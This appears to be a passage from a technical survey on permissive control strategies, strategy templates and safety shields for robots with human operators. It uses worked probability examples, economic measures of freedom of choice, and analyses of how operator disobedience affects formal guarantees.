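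Anand and colleagues call a template winning if every strategy that follows it achieves the goal from every state where that is possible. This is soundness for every state, except that a template sets conditions on the run instead of listing actions. They call a winning template maximally permissive if every winning strategy follows it, which makes it the counterpart of a most permissive multi-strategy.

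Templates for pure safety requirements are maximally permissive, and so is the one for the wait-or-go example, where waiting forever is the only way to fail. Templates for recurring goals can be sound yet exclude strategies that work. Suppose a robot must visit a delivery point again and again. From its yard it can take a direct road, or try a gate whose keeper either lets it through to the delivery point or sends it back. Trying the gate first, and taking the direct road whenever the keeper refuses, always works. But the algorithm puts the direct road in a live group of its own, because it is the only move that doesn't depend on the keeper. If the keeper always opens the gate, a robot following this strategy makes every delivery but never uses the direct road, so it breaks the template.

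Anand and colleagues mention an older kind of template that captures every winning strategy. They say it is more complicated, harder to compute, and loses many joint solutions when someone combines several requirements.

A more serious problem for a human operator is that a template gives no guidance on when to act. With a list of allowed actions, the operator can check each choice as they make it. In the wait-or-go example, no single wait violates the template, not even the thousandth, so neither the operator nor any monitoring software can ever identify a moment when the rule was broken.

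Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, deal with this by shifting the probabilities that a learned policy assigns to its actions towards progress, taking into account what the robot has done so far. A user can change the strength of the shift during operation, for instance to send the robot to its charging station urgently when the battery is low. The method doesn't carry over directly to a human operator, because it needs a probability for each action and a person pressing a button doesn't supply any.

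For many jobs, a deadline would be more useful. If the robot must leave within six turns, an engineer can add a turn count to the state and forbid a sixth wait. The requirement is then a safety requirement, which has a most permissive set, and the operator can see how many waits are left. However, the model becomes larger, and the engineer has to choose a deadline that may be somewhat arbitrary.

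### Planning around a person with other plans

Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance*, use templates for a robot that shares a workspace with a person. Unlike in the delivery example, software chooses from the robot's template, and the person is part of the robot's environment. The person has their own goal, which the robot doesn't know.

In the main demonstration, a robot arm and a person took turns placing or removing blocks on a grid of nine cells. The arm's task was to keep returning to arrangements with at least four occupied cells and no two occupied cells side by side. The person might be trying to fill a diagonal. The two aims are compatible, but if the arm keeps working toward a different arrangement, it can prevent both itself and the person from ever succeeding. No robot strategy can guarantee the task if the person keeps obstructing it,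 so ordinary methods that require success whatever the person does return no strategy.

The method therefore computes two templates. The person's template describes the cooperation that the robot needs, and every run in which the robot achieves its task complies with this template. The robot's template guarantees the task as long as the person follows theirs. The person's template is so broad because, as Nayak (2026) explains in *Permissive Assumptions in Logical Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, overly restrictive assumptions limit the behaviour that a system can safely accommodate.

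The robot adapts by choosing at random among the actions its template currently allows. If one choice makes no progress because the person is busy with something else, the run returns to the same state, and the robot may try another. It doesn't infer the person's goal. Adapting this way may take many attempts, and it works best if failed attempts take little effort and can be undone, as they can with blocks.

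The robot always warns the person about an available action that is unsafe for the robot's task. It also records how often the person takes co-live actions or avoids live ones. When that frequency rises above a threshold α between 0 and 1, the robot asks the person to cooperate, for example by removing a certain block, until the frequency falls below α again.

The game for the arm had about 7,000 states, and building it and the templates took about 6 seconds before the session began. This shows the method can run on real equipment, but Gitelson and colleagues don't report success rates for the arm or measurements of how people responded to it.

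Gitelson and colleagues measured results in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen in which two players cook soups. The model of this kitchen had about 68,000 states, and the templates took around 3 minutes to compute. A program took the person's role and chose moves at random according to its recipe. Each run ended after ten soups or 500 moves, and they repeated it ten times for thresholds between 0 and 0.10.

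| Robot's recipe | Simulated person's recipe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 3 onions | exactly 3 onions | both recipes satisfied throughout, with no requests |
| exactly 3 onions | exactly 2 onions | at α = 0.07, each recipe satisfied about half the time |
| at least 2 onions | at most 2 onions | person's recipe always satisfied; robot's in over 70% of runs, rising to 95% with more requests |

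The first result is the least surprising, because every soup the person wants also suits the robot. In the second, no soup can satisfy both recipes, but the players can take turns because each only has to keep producing its own soup. Raising the threshold made the robot more tolerant and shifted production towards the person's recipe. The even split came from choosing α well, since the templates don't guarantee fairness. The formal guarantee would hold even if the robot got only one soup in a thousand, as long as it kept getting them forever.

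Gitelson and colleagues also say that the resulting cooperation goes far beyond what existing methods can do, but they did not run any competing method. They argue that the closest existing method, which gives advice based on a fixed robot strategy, handles only tasks that end, so a fair comparison would have required changing the task.

The guarantee assumes that the person takes turns with the robot, makes only moves that the model contains, always avoids unsafe actions, and eventually heeds the robot's requests. Someone who ignores the requests can block the task forever. The guarantee can also fail for tasks with co-live conditions when the threshold α is above 0. Suppose the robot must eventually leave a table clear for good, but the person puts a cup back on one move in twenty. With α at 0.10, the robot never asks them to stop, and the table never stays clear. The soup tasks avoid this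 problem because they only require progress to recur, and it does if the person cooperates nine times out of ten.

### Simultaneous moves

Turn-based games model board games and production lines well, but they fit less well when agents act at the same time, as when two people empty a dishwasher. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* extends the method to games with simultaneous moves. In its example, two robots on a small grid each move clockwise or anticlockwise, and one of them must reach a green cell that the other does not occupy. Whichever direction it commits to, the other robot can stop it, so it can succeed with probability 1 only by choosing its direction at random.

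The template's conditions must then apply to probabilities. For a live condition, the probabilities of the actions that would make progress must add up to infinity over the visits to the relevant states. For a co-live condition, the probabilities of the restricted actions must have a finite sum.

The wait-or-go example shows why a positive probability on every turn isn't enough. Suppose the operator goes on turn n with probability 1/(n + 1)². These probabilities add up to only about 0.64, and the chance that the operator waits forever is

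(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × … = 1/2

If the operator instead goes on turn n with probability 1/(n + 1), the sum of these probabilities is infinite and the operator eventually goes with probability 1. But the chance of still waiting after n turns is 1/(n + 1), so the average wait is infinite. A sound template for progress can therefore allow a strategy that is too slow to be acceptable in practice.

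The paper proves that its templates are sound and that, wherever a winning strategy exists, at least one follows the template. As with turn-taking, only the safety templates are maximally permissive. In a test with the two robots, the opponent chose its moves with fixed probabilities that the controlled robot didn't know. The controlled robot estimated them from the moves it observed and adjusted its own probabilities within the template, which let it reach its goal much faster. Unlike the random choice in the kitchen, this method adapts to what the other player does, but a person's habits are seldom as constant as that opponent's.

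### Games with chance

*Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control* (Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo, 2024) adds chance to turn-based games. The controller must achieve its goal with probability 1, whatever the environment does. When the goal is to reach a target once, the template forbids actions that make success uncertain and marks as co-live every action that keeps the run in states from which it could still avoid the target forever.

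Another procedure uses co-live actions instead of deleting them. All actions start with the same weight, and each use of a co-live action multiplies its weight by a factor below 1. With a factor of one half, the software in the wait-or-go example waits with probability 1/2 on the first turn, then 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9 if it keeps waiting. Any finite number of waits remains possible, but the probability of four in a row is 1 in 270.

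Suppose the operator may wait at a sticky gate or try to pass it, and each attempt succeeds with probability one half. A failed attempt leaves the robot where it was, so the template marks both waiting and trying as co-live. That is correct as a condition on runs, because a robot that gets through makes only finitely many attempts. But the simple method deletes all co-live actions, which would leave the operator with no available action at the gate. The procedure with shrinking weights keeps both actions, and the robot gets through with probability 1.

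This extension does not help the original delivery robot, because no strategy gets it to the delivery point with probability 1. The robot still needs a multi-strategy computed for its bound of 0.90.

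## What counting actions misses about an operator's preferences

Counting allowed actions does not distinguish between the delivery robot's two optimal multi-strategies, though the operator may well prefer one of them. An engineer who knows something about the operator's preferences can write them into the property or change the measure of permissiveness.

### Writing preferences into the property

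Chen and colleagues take the first approach. They describe a preference as a set of weights, one per goal, that add up to 1. The best strategy has the lowest weighted total. Each weight may lie anywhere in an interval.

Suppose the rescue robot's weight on distance is between 0.2 and 0.7, and its weight on risk, meaning the number of fire zones passed, is between 0.5 and 0.9. The weights sum to 1, so a distance weight above 0.5 would leave less than 0.5 for risk. The possible (distance, risk) pairs therefore run from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.5, 0.5).

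A route is Pareto optimal if no other route improves on it in one goal without being worse in another. Three routes on the map qualify. With equal weights, the best one has an expected distance of 6.66 and an expected risk of 1.12. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the best one has a distance of 8.89 and no risk. The third route is shorter and riskier, and no weights in the range favour it. (The distances are not whole numbers because each move fails with probability 0.1 and the robot has to try again, so six blocks take about 6/0.9 moves.)

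Chen and colleagues then take the lowest and highest values of each goal among the preferred routes. A multi-strategy is sound if every compliant strategy has an expected distance between 6.66 and 8.89 and an expected risk between 0 and 1.12. The optimal multi-strategy for this map has exactly two compliant strategies, the two preferred routes. This leaves the operator a sensible choice between going past one fire and taking two extra blocks to avoid it.

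The operator's freedom here comes from the engineer's uncertainty about what the operator wants. If the engineer knew the weights exactly and they favoured a single route, the lower and upper bounds would coincide, and the operator could choose only between strategies that tie on every goal. Widening the intervals increased the number of states with a choice from 1 to 5,996 in the largest drone model and from 7,939 to 23,605 in the largest scheduling model.

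### Sound routes that nobody in the range would choose

The bounds apply to each goal separately, so they also allow a route with a distance of 8.89 and a risk of 1.12. No operator who cares about both goals would choose this route, however they weight them, because one preferred route is shorter and equally risky, and the other is equally long and has no risk.

Such a route can arise when an operator combines parts of two good routes, for example by setting out on the long way round and then taking a connecting road back past the fire. The definition would permit this, although the set computed for this map doesn't. Maximising permissiveness makes the problem worse, because the program will add a connecting road whenever the totals stay within the bounds.

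A better requirement would limit how much worse a compliant strategy can be than the best one for the same weights:

| Distance, risk | Excess over the best total, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Excess over the best total, weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.66, 1.12 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 8.89, 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 8.89, 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.90 |

A limit of 0.6 allows both preferred routes and excludes the bad one. Checking this limit at the two ends of the weight range is enough. A strategy's weighted total changes linearly with the weights, and the best achievable total is the lowest of many such lines, so the gap between them is largest at one end. Each check is an ordinary bound on an expected cost, which the existing integer programs can handle.

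With three or more goals, the method can also exclude a route that some operators in the range would like best. Chen and colleagues define the bounds using all the preferred points in the range, but their algorithm looks only at the extreme weights. Suppose time has a weight of exactly 0.5, and risk and fuel share the rest, with at least 0.1 each:

| Route | Time | Risk | Fuel | Total at 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | Total at 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Total at 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |
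|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 4 | 10 | 0 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Hill | 4 | 0 | 10 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Direct | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The algorithm finds the harbour and hill routes, which both take 4 units of time, and so requires every route to take exactly 4. This excludes the direct route for being too fast, although that route is best for anyone who cares equally about risk and fuel. This can't happen with two goals, because the values change steadily from one end of the range to the other.

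The effect of the weights also depends on the units. Equal weights in the rescue example mean that passing one more fire zone is as bad as driving one more block. If a block is 100 metres long and the engineer enters distances in kilometres, the same weights mean that one fire zone is as bad as ten blocks. The safe route is then best throughout the range, and the operator no longer has a choice. Someone who says that distance and risk matter equally has probably not thought about how many blocks of driving are as bad as one fire zone.

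### Counting one road twice

Preferences in the property limit what a set may contain, but the program still chooses among the sound sets by counting allowed pairs, so the result depends on how the modeller lists the actions. Suppose the short way over the delivery robot's first stretch has a left and a right lane, and the modeller enters them as two actions. Leaving the choice on the first stretch now gives four allowed pairs and leaving it on the second gives three, so the two options no longer tie, even though the road is the same.

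A finer list of actions can also outweigh a real choice. Suppose the second stretch has two different short ways, a bridge and a tunnel, and the first has only one. The largest sound set then leaves the choice on the second stretch and has four pairs. If three lanes are listed on the first stretch, a set that leaves the choice there has five pairs, so the operator gets a choice of lanes but loses the choice between bridge and tunnel.

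Nobody would deliberately model a delivery road like this, but many real models have no natural list of actions. Tang and colleagues' sepsis model divides continuous doses into bands. Dividing one drug's doses more finely would raise the count wherever that drug's dose can vary safely, and an optimiser would then remove other choices to keep those doses available.

### Cheap points in rarely visited states

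Allowing a bad action in a state lowers the chance of success by the probability of reaching that state multiplied by the harm the action does there. The plain count gives one point for every allowed action, so the points that lower the chance of success least come from allowing bad actions in states the system rarely visits.

The robot ends up in the yard with the stairs on one trip in a hundred. Allowing the stairs lowers the worst-case chance of arriving by about 0.0098 if the operator otherwise goes slowly. Allowing the short way on one stretch lowers it by 0.0495, about five times as much, but adds the same amount to the count.

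With a requirement of 0.90 there is room for both, but suppose the requirement is 0.93 and there are five such yards, each entered on one trip in a hundred:

| Multi-strategy | Worst case | Allowed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Short way on one stretch, no stairs | 0.9306 | 8 |
| Slow way on both stretches, stairs in all five yards | 0.9311 | 12 |

A sound set that includes the short way cannot include any flight of stairs. The optimally permissive set therefore excludes the operator's only useful choice and includes five that can wreck the robot. With a single yard, the two kinds of set tie at four pairs, and the tie-break of Dräger and colleagues, which selects the set with the higher worst-case value, gives the one with the stairs.

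The shares that Huynh and colleagues report count every reachable state with a choice equally, however unlikely it is to be reached. A share of 99 per cent could mean that the operator can choose freely almost everywhere, or that the missing 1 per cent is in the few states that come up every day.

Counting forbidden actions can also lead to closing off whole areas. Suppose the robot could enter a market district with three junctions, each with four lanes, and the multi-strategy must forbid one lane at every junction the robot can reach. Opening the district means forbidding three actions. Closing it means forbidding only the turn into it, since the lanes inside can all stay on the list of allowed actions when the robot can't reach them. Closing the district therefore scores better under the plain count.

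Chen and colleagues try to avoid counting such useless options by penalising only forbidden actions in reachable states. Under that definition, the penalty is still 1 for closing the district and 3 for opening it. Their integer program, however, removes all actions from unreachable states and penalises those removals too. This raises the penalty for closing the district to 13, so the program opens it. They state that the two totals agree, but this is true only if the chosen set leaves every state reachable. In effect, the program maximises the number of allowed actions in reachable states, which is the better measure.

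### A theorem in favour of counting

Economists have argued about the same measure since the 1980s, when they began to ask how much freedom a person has in choosing from a set of options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible axioms leave counting as the only possible ranking:

1. Any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
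2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared option from both, doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

The proof can be illustrated with a robot's operator who could go slowly, take the short way or use a ferry. By the first axiom, "slow" alone and "short" alone offer the same freedom. By the third axiom, they remain equal when the ferry is added to both, so "slow or ferry" offers the same freedom as "short or ferry". Repeating the argument for other pairs and then for larger sets shows that sets of the same size always offer the same freedom. By the second axiom, "slow or short" offers more freedom than "slow". Adding the ferry to both shows that three options offer more freedom than two, and adding further options extends this result to sets of any size.

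Pattanaik and Xu call the result a "naive principle", and many economists have read the theorem as a reason to doubt the axioms. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, finds which axiom matters most by weakening the others. If a second option is only required not to reduce freedom, the axioms permit either counting or a ranking in which all sets are equal. If the third axiom applies to adding options but not to removing them, the axioms also permit counting up to a ceiling, beyond which further options add nothing. All these rankings ignore what the options are, because the first axiom treats options as interchangeable.

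Capping the count at two actions per state has some appeal for control policies. It amounts to counting the states in which the operator has any choice, a figure that Chen and colleagues report for their models. It also keeps the extra lane on the robot's first stretch from adding to the count, which restores the tie. But if the slow way had two lanes, a policy that allowed only those two would count as giving the operator a full choice.

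Even someone who accepts all three axioms has to decide what the options are, because the theorem is about one choice from one set, but the robot's operator makes a series of choices. The theorem supports the plain count if the options are state-action pairs, but if they are complete strategies, it supports the number of compliant strategies, which the sum of logarithms measures.

### Variety and value

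One objection to the axioms is that they ignore variety. Under the first axiom, a set containing only the left lane offers as much freedom as a set containing only the slow way. Under the third axiom, adding the right lane to both sets keeps them equal, even though the slow way and the right lane are different ways to travel and the two lanes are the same way.

Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002), in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, make this point with political parties. In a country with one centrist party and four others, a new left-wing party adds a lot of diversity if the four are right-wing but very little if they are similar left-wing parties, even though the count rises from five to six either way.

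Two measures take similarity into account. One sorts the options into as few groups as possible, with all the options in each group similar to one another, and counts the groups. The two lanes of the short way form one group and the slow way another, so splitting the short way doesn't change the count. If the only options are two lanes of the slow way, they form a single group, so they don't count as a choice.

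The other measure uses distances between options. It removes the option closest to the rest, records its distance to the nearest remaining one, and repeats this until one option is left. The score is the sum of the recorded distances. If the two lanes are 1 apart and each is 10 from the slow way, the three options score 1 + 10 = 11. The slow way and one lane score 10, and three ways that were all 10 apart would score 20. The extra lane adds only 1, which seems about right.

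A policy would still score higher on these measures for allowing the operator to drive down a flight of stairs as well as return to the road, because the two actions are very different. Bossert and colleagues say explicitly that they measure diversity and not whether diversity is desirable.

Counting also ignores how good the options are. Sen (1987) points out in *Freedom of Choice* that, in standard economic theory, a person who loses every option except the best one is no worse off. He questions whether this is reasonable, since people may value having a choice for its own sake. But he also distinguishes how much freedom someone has from how much that freedom contributes to their well-being. A count measures at most the first, while most reasons for giving an operator a multi-strategy concern the second. The exception is respect for professional judgement, but a doctor would hardly feel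 more respected if the list included a treatment that always fails.

The simpler replies each deal with part of the problem:

- Weights can reflect how useful an action is. Giving each lane a weight of one half restores the tie between the robot's two sets. But a set with only one lane then gets half the credit, although its operator has lost almost nothing. A sum of fixed weights can't express that two options are substitutes. Nor can the weights be negative, so the most an engineer can do about the stairs is give them a weight of 0 and let a tie-break on the worst case remove them.
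- Dynamic penalties favour the useful choice in the example with five yards, where the set with the stairs has a penalty of 1.99 and the best set with one short way and no stairs has a penalty of 1.04. If the requirement leaves room for the stairs as well, however, allowing them still lowers the penalty slightly.
- With logarithms, an extra lane adds 0.41, compared with 0.69 for a second option, so splitting still pays. The stairs are a second option in each yard and get full credit.

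Milani Fard and Pineau list another objective, left for later work, which is to maximise the smallest gap in value between an allowed and a forbidden action in the same state. Splitting a road into identical lanes doesn't affect this measure, and forbidding one lane while allowing another would reduce the gap to zero. But the measure depends only on the state with the smallest gap, so it barely reflects how much choice the operator has in other states.

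Foster's more promising approach considers every preference that the person might turn out to have. One set offers at least as much freedom as another if, under each of these preferences, its best option is at least as good as the other's. The stairs add nothing, because no plausible preference ranks them first. A second lane adds nothing if operators don't care which lane they use. The short way does add something, because an operator in a hurry would prefer it.

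If only one preference is possible, this approach values a set by its best option alone. If every ordering of the options is possible, it can rank one set above another only when the first contains the second. Foster also discusses economist Kenneth Arrow's version, which gives each preference a probability and values a set by the expected value of its best option. When all orderings are equally likely, this version can reduce to counting the options. Counting is therefore reasonable for someone who knows nothing about what the operator wants, but an engineer who knows that operators don't want to wreck the robot can do better.

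### What a choice is worth

The value of a set depends on who chooses from it. Foster notes that if a mortal enemy chose for you, you would judge a set by its worst option, and a larger set could only hurt you. The soundness of a multi-strategy also depends on its worst option, but for an operator who picks well, the best option matters.

Picking well adds something only if the operator knows more than the model does. Let i stand for what the operator knows and the model lacks, and u(a, i) for how good action a is in the light of it. For an operator who uses the information perfectly, the choice in state s is worth

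E[max over a in θ(s) of u(a, i)] − max over a in θ(s) of E[u(a, i)]

The first term is the average result when the operator picks the best action each time. The second is the result of always giving the best single instruction. The difference is zero if the same action is best for every i.

In the icy-road example, an operator who can see the ice and may choose on the second stretch completes the trip with probability about 0.985, compared with 0.980 for the best single strategy. A set that allows a choice on the first stretch instead has the same count, but it doesn't raise the chance of completing the trip if ice never forms on that stretch.

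Information about what matters on the day works in the same way. Suppose a failed trip costs 100 units, so the extra risk of 0.05 on the short way from the halfway point costs 5. On one day in five a customer is waiting and the time saved is worth 10. On other days it is worth 1. The table gives the average gain over always going slowly:

| Rule at the halfway point | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Always slow | 0 |
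| Always short | −2.2 |
| Operator takes the short way only when a customer is waiting | 1 |

The choice is worth 1 unit per trip. If a customer were waiting every day, always taking the short way would gain 5 units, and a choice would add nothing. A choice would also add nothing if the software received information about waiting customers, because a single strategy could then use it.

The formula also shows that listing near-identical actions is worthwhile only when the operator could learn something that favours one over another. If each lane of the short way is closed on one day in ten and the operator can see this in advance, a set with one of those lanes is worth 0.9. Adding the other lane raises the value to 0.99 if the lanes close independently, but leaves it at 0.9 if a fallen tree always blocks both.

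*Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) studies private information by simulating a doctor who decides at each visit whether to give a drug. The drug's effect depends on the patient's hormone level, mood and wealth, but for privacy reasons the software sees only the hormone level. Even with a complete model of how the treatment works, the software did no better than choosing at random, and the doctor did worse. Software that was also told what the doctor intended to do outperformed both.

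This is possible because the doctor's intention depends on the patient's mood and wealth, so it reveals something about both even when the intended treatment is wrong. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the best software that takes the human's intention into account does at least as well as the best software that ignores it, and that it gains nothing if the human's decision depends only on what the software can already observe.

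But in their system, the software makes the final decision. A multi-strategy would leave that decision to a doctor who does worse than chance, and soundness would only limit the damage. For the choice to improve results, the operator must therefore have private information and use it well. In the example with the waiting customer, an operator who picks the wrong way with probability e on any day gains 1 − 4.2e on average. If e is above about 0.24, always going slowly is better.

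No program can maximise the value of choice from the model alone, because the formula needs probabilities for the information that the model lacks. But an engineer can ask operators where they notice things that the software doesn't detect, and give more weight to the actions available there. For the delivery robot, asking which stretch gets icy could be enough to decide between the two optimal sets.

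## When the operator steps outside the allowed set

Soundness covers only operators who keep to the allowed set. Suppose the delivery robot's multi-strategy allows both ways over the first stretch and only the slow way over the second, but the operator takes the short way over the second stretch anyway with probability q. In the worst case they have also taken the short way over the first, as the set permits, and the robot arrives with probability

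0.94 × (0.99 − 0.05q)

The calculation is the same as for software that allows the short way at random, so the guarantee again holds as long as q is at most about 0.65, which means the operator could ignore the restriction on nearly two trips in three. The limit is this high only because the set's worst case, 0.9306, is well above the requirement. If the requirement were 0.93, q could be at most about 0.013.

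### How much disobedience a guarantee can absorb

Suppose an operator reaches a certain state with probability ρ, at most once per trip, and takes a forbidden action there with probability q. Let Δ be how much lower the chance of success is after that action than after the worst allowed one. With a worst-case value of W and a required probability of p, the guarantee is sure to survive as long as

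q ≤ (W − p) / (ρ · Δ)

For an operator who took the short way first, W − p is 0.0306, ρ is 0.94 and Δ is 0.05, so the upper limit on q is again 0.65. If the forbidden action at the halfway point were driving into a river, Δ would be 0.99 and q could be at most about 0.033. A list of allowed actions doesn't distinguish between these two prohibitions, though the operator has far more reason to respect the second.

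When the operator may disobey in any state, the small harms add up. The worst case then follows from an equation like the one for W, in which the operator takes the worst allowed action with probability 1 − q and the worst action of all with probability q:

W_q(s) = (1 − q) · min over a in θ(s) of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · W_q(s′) + q · min over all a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · W_q(s′)

On a road of ten stretches where the set allows only the slow way, the robot arrives with probability 0.904 if the operator always follows the set. If the operator takes the short way on one stretch in a hundred, the probability falls to slightly below 0.90.

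### Advice, enforcement and blending

A designer can respond to disobedience in three ways: treat the allowed set as advice that the operator is free to ignore, have software block every action outside it, or have software blend the operator's command with one of its own.

The table compares the three in the earlier icy-road example, for a robot that took the short way over the first stretch and must take the slow way over the second. The short way over the second stretch fails with probability 0.12 on icy days and never on dry ones. Blending here means the robot follows the operator's command half the time and otherwise takes the slow way. In the last row, a flood that the model leaves out has made the slow way impassable, and any robot that tries it breaks down.

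| What the operator asks for on the second stretch | Advice | Enforcement | Blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the slow way | 0.931 | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| Always the short way | 0.884 | 0.931 | 0.907 |
| The short way on dry days only | 0.935 | 0.931 | 0.933 |
| The short way on icy days only | 0.879 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
| The short way because of the flood | 0.884 | 0 | 0.442 |

If the software only advises, the operator can still choose any action, but the guarantee depends on how often they disobey. Enforcing the allowed set makes the guarantee hold whatever the operator asks for, provided that the model is right. When the model is wrong, enforcement may do little harm, such as keeping the robot off a road that the operator knows is dry, or it may destroy the robot by forcing it onto a route that the operator can see is flooded.

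An override button would solve the flood problem, but the policy would again only advise operators instead of restricting them. The designer could at least record how often operators use the button, and the formula above gives the rate at which the guarantee lapses.

Blending needs more explanation. Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016), in *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*, describe a wheelchair user who is crossing a room where a robotic vacuum cleaner moves about at random. The user heads straight for the exit, while the software knows roughly where the cleaner is likely to go. In each state s, the blended strategy takes action a with probability

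b(s) · (the human's probability of a) + (1 − b(s)) · (the machine's probability of a)

where b(s) is the weight on the human. The probabilities are necessary because, as Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, point out, "up" and "right" have no single command halfway between them. With separate actions, blending therefore amounts to a lottery over whose command the robot follows.

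For the delivery robot, the guarantee holds for every operator as long as the weight on the human is at most 0.65, for the same reason that q can be as high as 0.65. Jansen and colleagues' guarantee is weaker. They learn a typical human strategy from recorded behaviour, and the blended result meets the requirement assuming the user behaves like that strategy.

One of their small examples shows why this assumption matters. It has two choices in a row, each between a riskier action that leads towards a bad state with probability 0.6 and a safer one that does so with probability 0.4. The probability of reaching the bad state must not exceed 0.21. A human who picks at random reaches it with probability 0.25, and the safest strategy with probability 0.16. Blending the two meets the limit if the human's weight is at most about 0.58. But if the actual user always picks the riskier action, a blend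 at that maximum weight reaches the bad state with probability 0.27.

Cubuktepe and colleagues look for the blended strategy that meets the requirement while departing as little as possible from what the human would do. They reason that people usually prefer to keep as much control as they can and may object if the robot's commands differ greatly from theirs, and that taking control away entirely is worse in this respect. Still, people may find a command that sometimes has no effect, for no visible reason, harder to work with than a fixed prohibition.

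### Shields and the total risk

Software that enforces the allowed set is usually a shield. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, distinguish two kinds. A pre-emptive shield offers only safe actions, while a post-posed shield waits for a choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. Heck and colleagues note that, for strategies without randomness, a pre-emptive shield without memory is essentially the same as a multi-strategy.

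Politowicz and colleagues require a shield to have guaranteed correctness and minimal interference, which correspond roughly to soundness and permissiveness. Their shield also blocks every action known to rule out the best result, yet they still count it as minimally interfering. Blocking these actions speeds up training a program, but it would deny a human operator the slightly inferior alternatives that a multi-strategy is supposed to offer.

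If the requirement is never to enter a bad state, a shield loses nothing by checking each action separately. Many shields for probabilistic requirements also check actions separately, and so make the mistake, described earlier, of assuming that later choices will be careful. One common rule compares an action's risk with the lowest achievable risk. *Towards Responsible AI*, a 2025 thesis, illustrates this rule with a factor λ of one half. If the safest strategy reaches a bad state with probability 10 per cent, the shield allows any action after which the agent can keep the risk at or below 20 per cent.

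At the delivery robot's halfway point, the lowest risk is 0.01 and the short way's risk is 0.06, so the shield allows the short way if λ is at most 0.167. At the depot, the lowest total risk is 0.0199, and taking the short way and then going slowly has a risk of 0.0694, so the shield allows the short way if λ is at most 0.287. Values of λ between these two thresholds produce one of the sound sets. At λ = 0.15, the shield allows both short ways, and the worst case falls to 0.8836. The designer can't tell this from λ alone, so they still have to calculate the total risk.

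Setting an absolute limit in each state doesn't help. The shield in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows an action if the agent can still meet the limit from the current state, ignoring the risk it has already taken. With a limit of 0.10, it lets the robot's operator take both short ways, because the operator can keep the risk to 0.0694 from the depot and to 0.06 from the halfway point. In states where no action meets the limit, the shield still leaves the operator some options by allowing the action that comes closest and any others within a chosen range of it.

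Heck and colleagues measured how far the risk can exceed the permitted level. In a power-management benchmark with a permitted risk of 0.01, a per-step shield allowed nearly every action a reckless program proposed, and the risk of reaching a bad state was 0.479. Their own shield, built from recorded runs, kept the risk at 0.01 and still allowed 79 per cent of the program's actions, compared with 77 per cent for a classical shield that accepts no extra risk. In a drone delivery benchmark with a permitted risk of 0.2, their shield allowed 66 per cent of actions and the classical shield allowed 21 per cent.

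One remedy is to give each step a share of the total allowed risk. In *RECREG* (2026), the shield allows an action at step t only if a safe backup strategy could take over afterwards and keep the remaining risk below a budget ε_t. If the backup is safe enough from the start and the budgets add up to at most ε, the total risk is at most ε. With ε = 0.10, budgets of 0.07 and 0.03 for the robot's two steps allow the short way only on the first stretch, and budgets of 0.035 and 0.065 allow it only on the second. So the designer must choose between the two optimal sets here too. The rule is also cautious on long trips, because each check includes all the remaining risk.

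*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead includes the remaining risk allowance in the state, and proves that every memoryless policy in the enlarged model keeps the total risk within the bound. If the robot leaves the depot with an allowance of 0.10, it has (0.10 − 0.06)/0.94, or about 0.043, left after taking the short way, and (0.10 − 0.01)/0.99, or about 0.091, after taking the slow way. Only the larger remainder is enough to take the short way from the halfway point. This reproduces the earlier rule with memory that lets the operator take the short way once, on either stretch.

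Heck and colleagues prove that for any permitted risk strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which no shield, even one that keeps track of risk, can make every policy safe and also leave every safe policy unchanged. The earlier example of a robot that leaves by one of two gates at random shows why. At either gate, the slow way has a risk of 0.01 and the short way 0.16, and the total risk must not exceed 0.10. A shield observes only the gate the robot used, so it has to rely on an assumption about what the robot would have done at the other.

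- An "optimistic" shield assumes that the operator would have been as careful as possible at the other gate. Taking the short way then adds only 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 to the minimum risk of 0.01, so the shield allows it at both gates. The total risk can reach 0.16.
- A "pessimistic" shield assumes the worst about the other gate and therefore blocks the short way at both. The total risk stays at 0.01, and the operator never has a choice.
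- A "saturated" shield is safe and can't allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. One such shield allows the short way at the north gate only, with a total risk of 0.085.

The rule must be fixed before the trip. If the software first detected which gate the robot used, and then allowed the short way there because the other gate was still restricted, it would allow the short way on every trip. Heck and colleagues prove that updating a shield during a run can make it unsafe in this way, even if each version would be safe on its own.

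### Predicting the operator's lapses

A designer who knows something about how an operator errs can include it in the model. In their drone study, Feng and colleagues model operator behaviour as chance in an MDP when they can assign probabilities to it, and otherwise use a two-player game in which an opponent chooses the behaviour.

Fatigue could change the delivery robot's best set. Suppose a fresh operator ignores a prohibition with probability 0.2 and a tired one with probability 0.8. The set with a choice on the first stretch is sound for the fresh operator but not for the tired one, whose worst-case probability of arrival is 0.94 × 0.95 = 0.893. Forbidding the short way on both stretches raises that probability to 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, which is enough for soundness, even though the tired operator still takes the short way 80 per cent of the time on each. An operator who usually ignores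 prohibitions can therefore need a stricter set, because obeying the added prohibition even occasionally makes arrival more likely.

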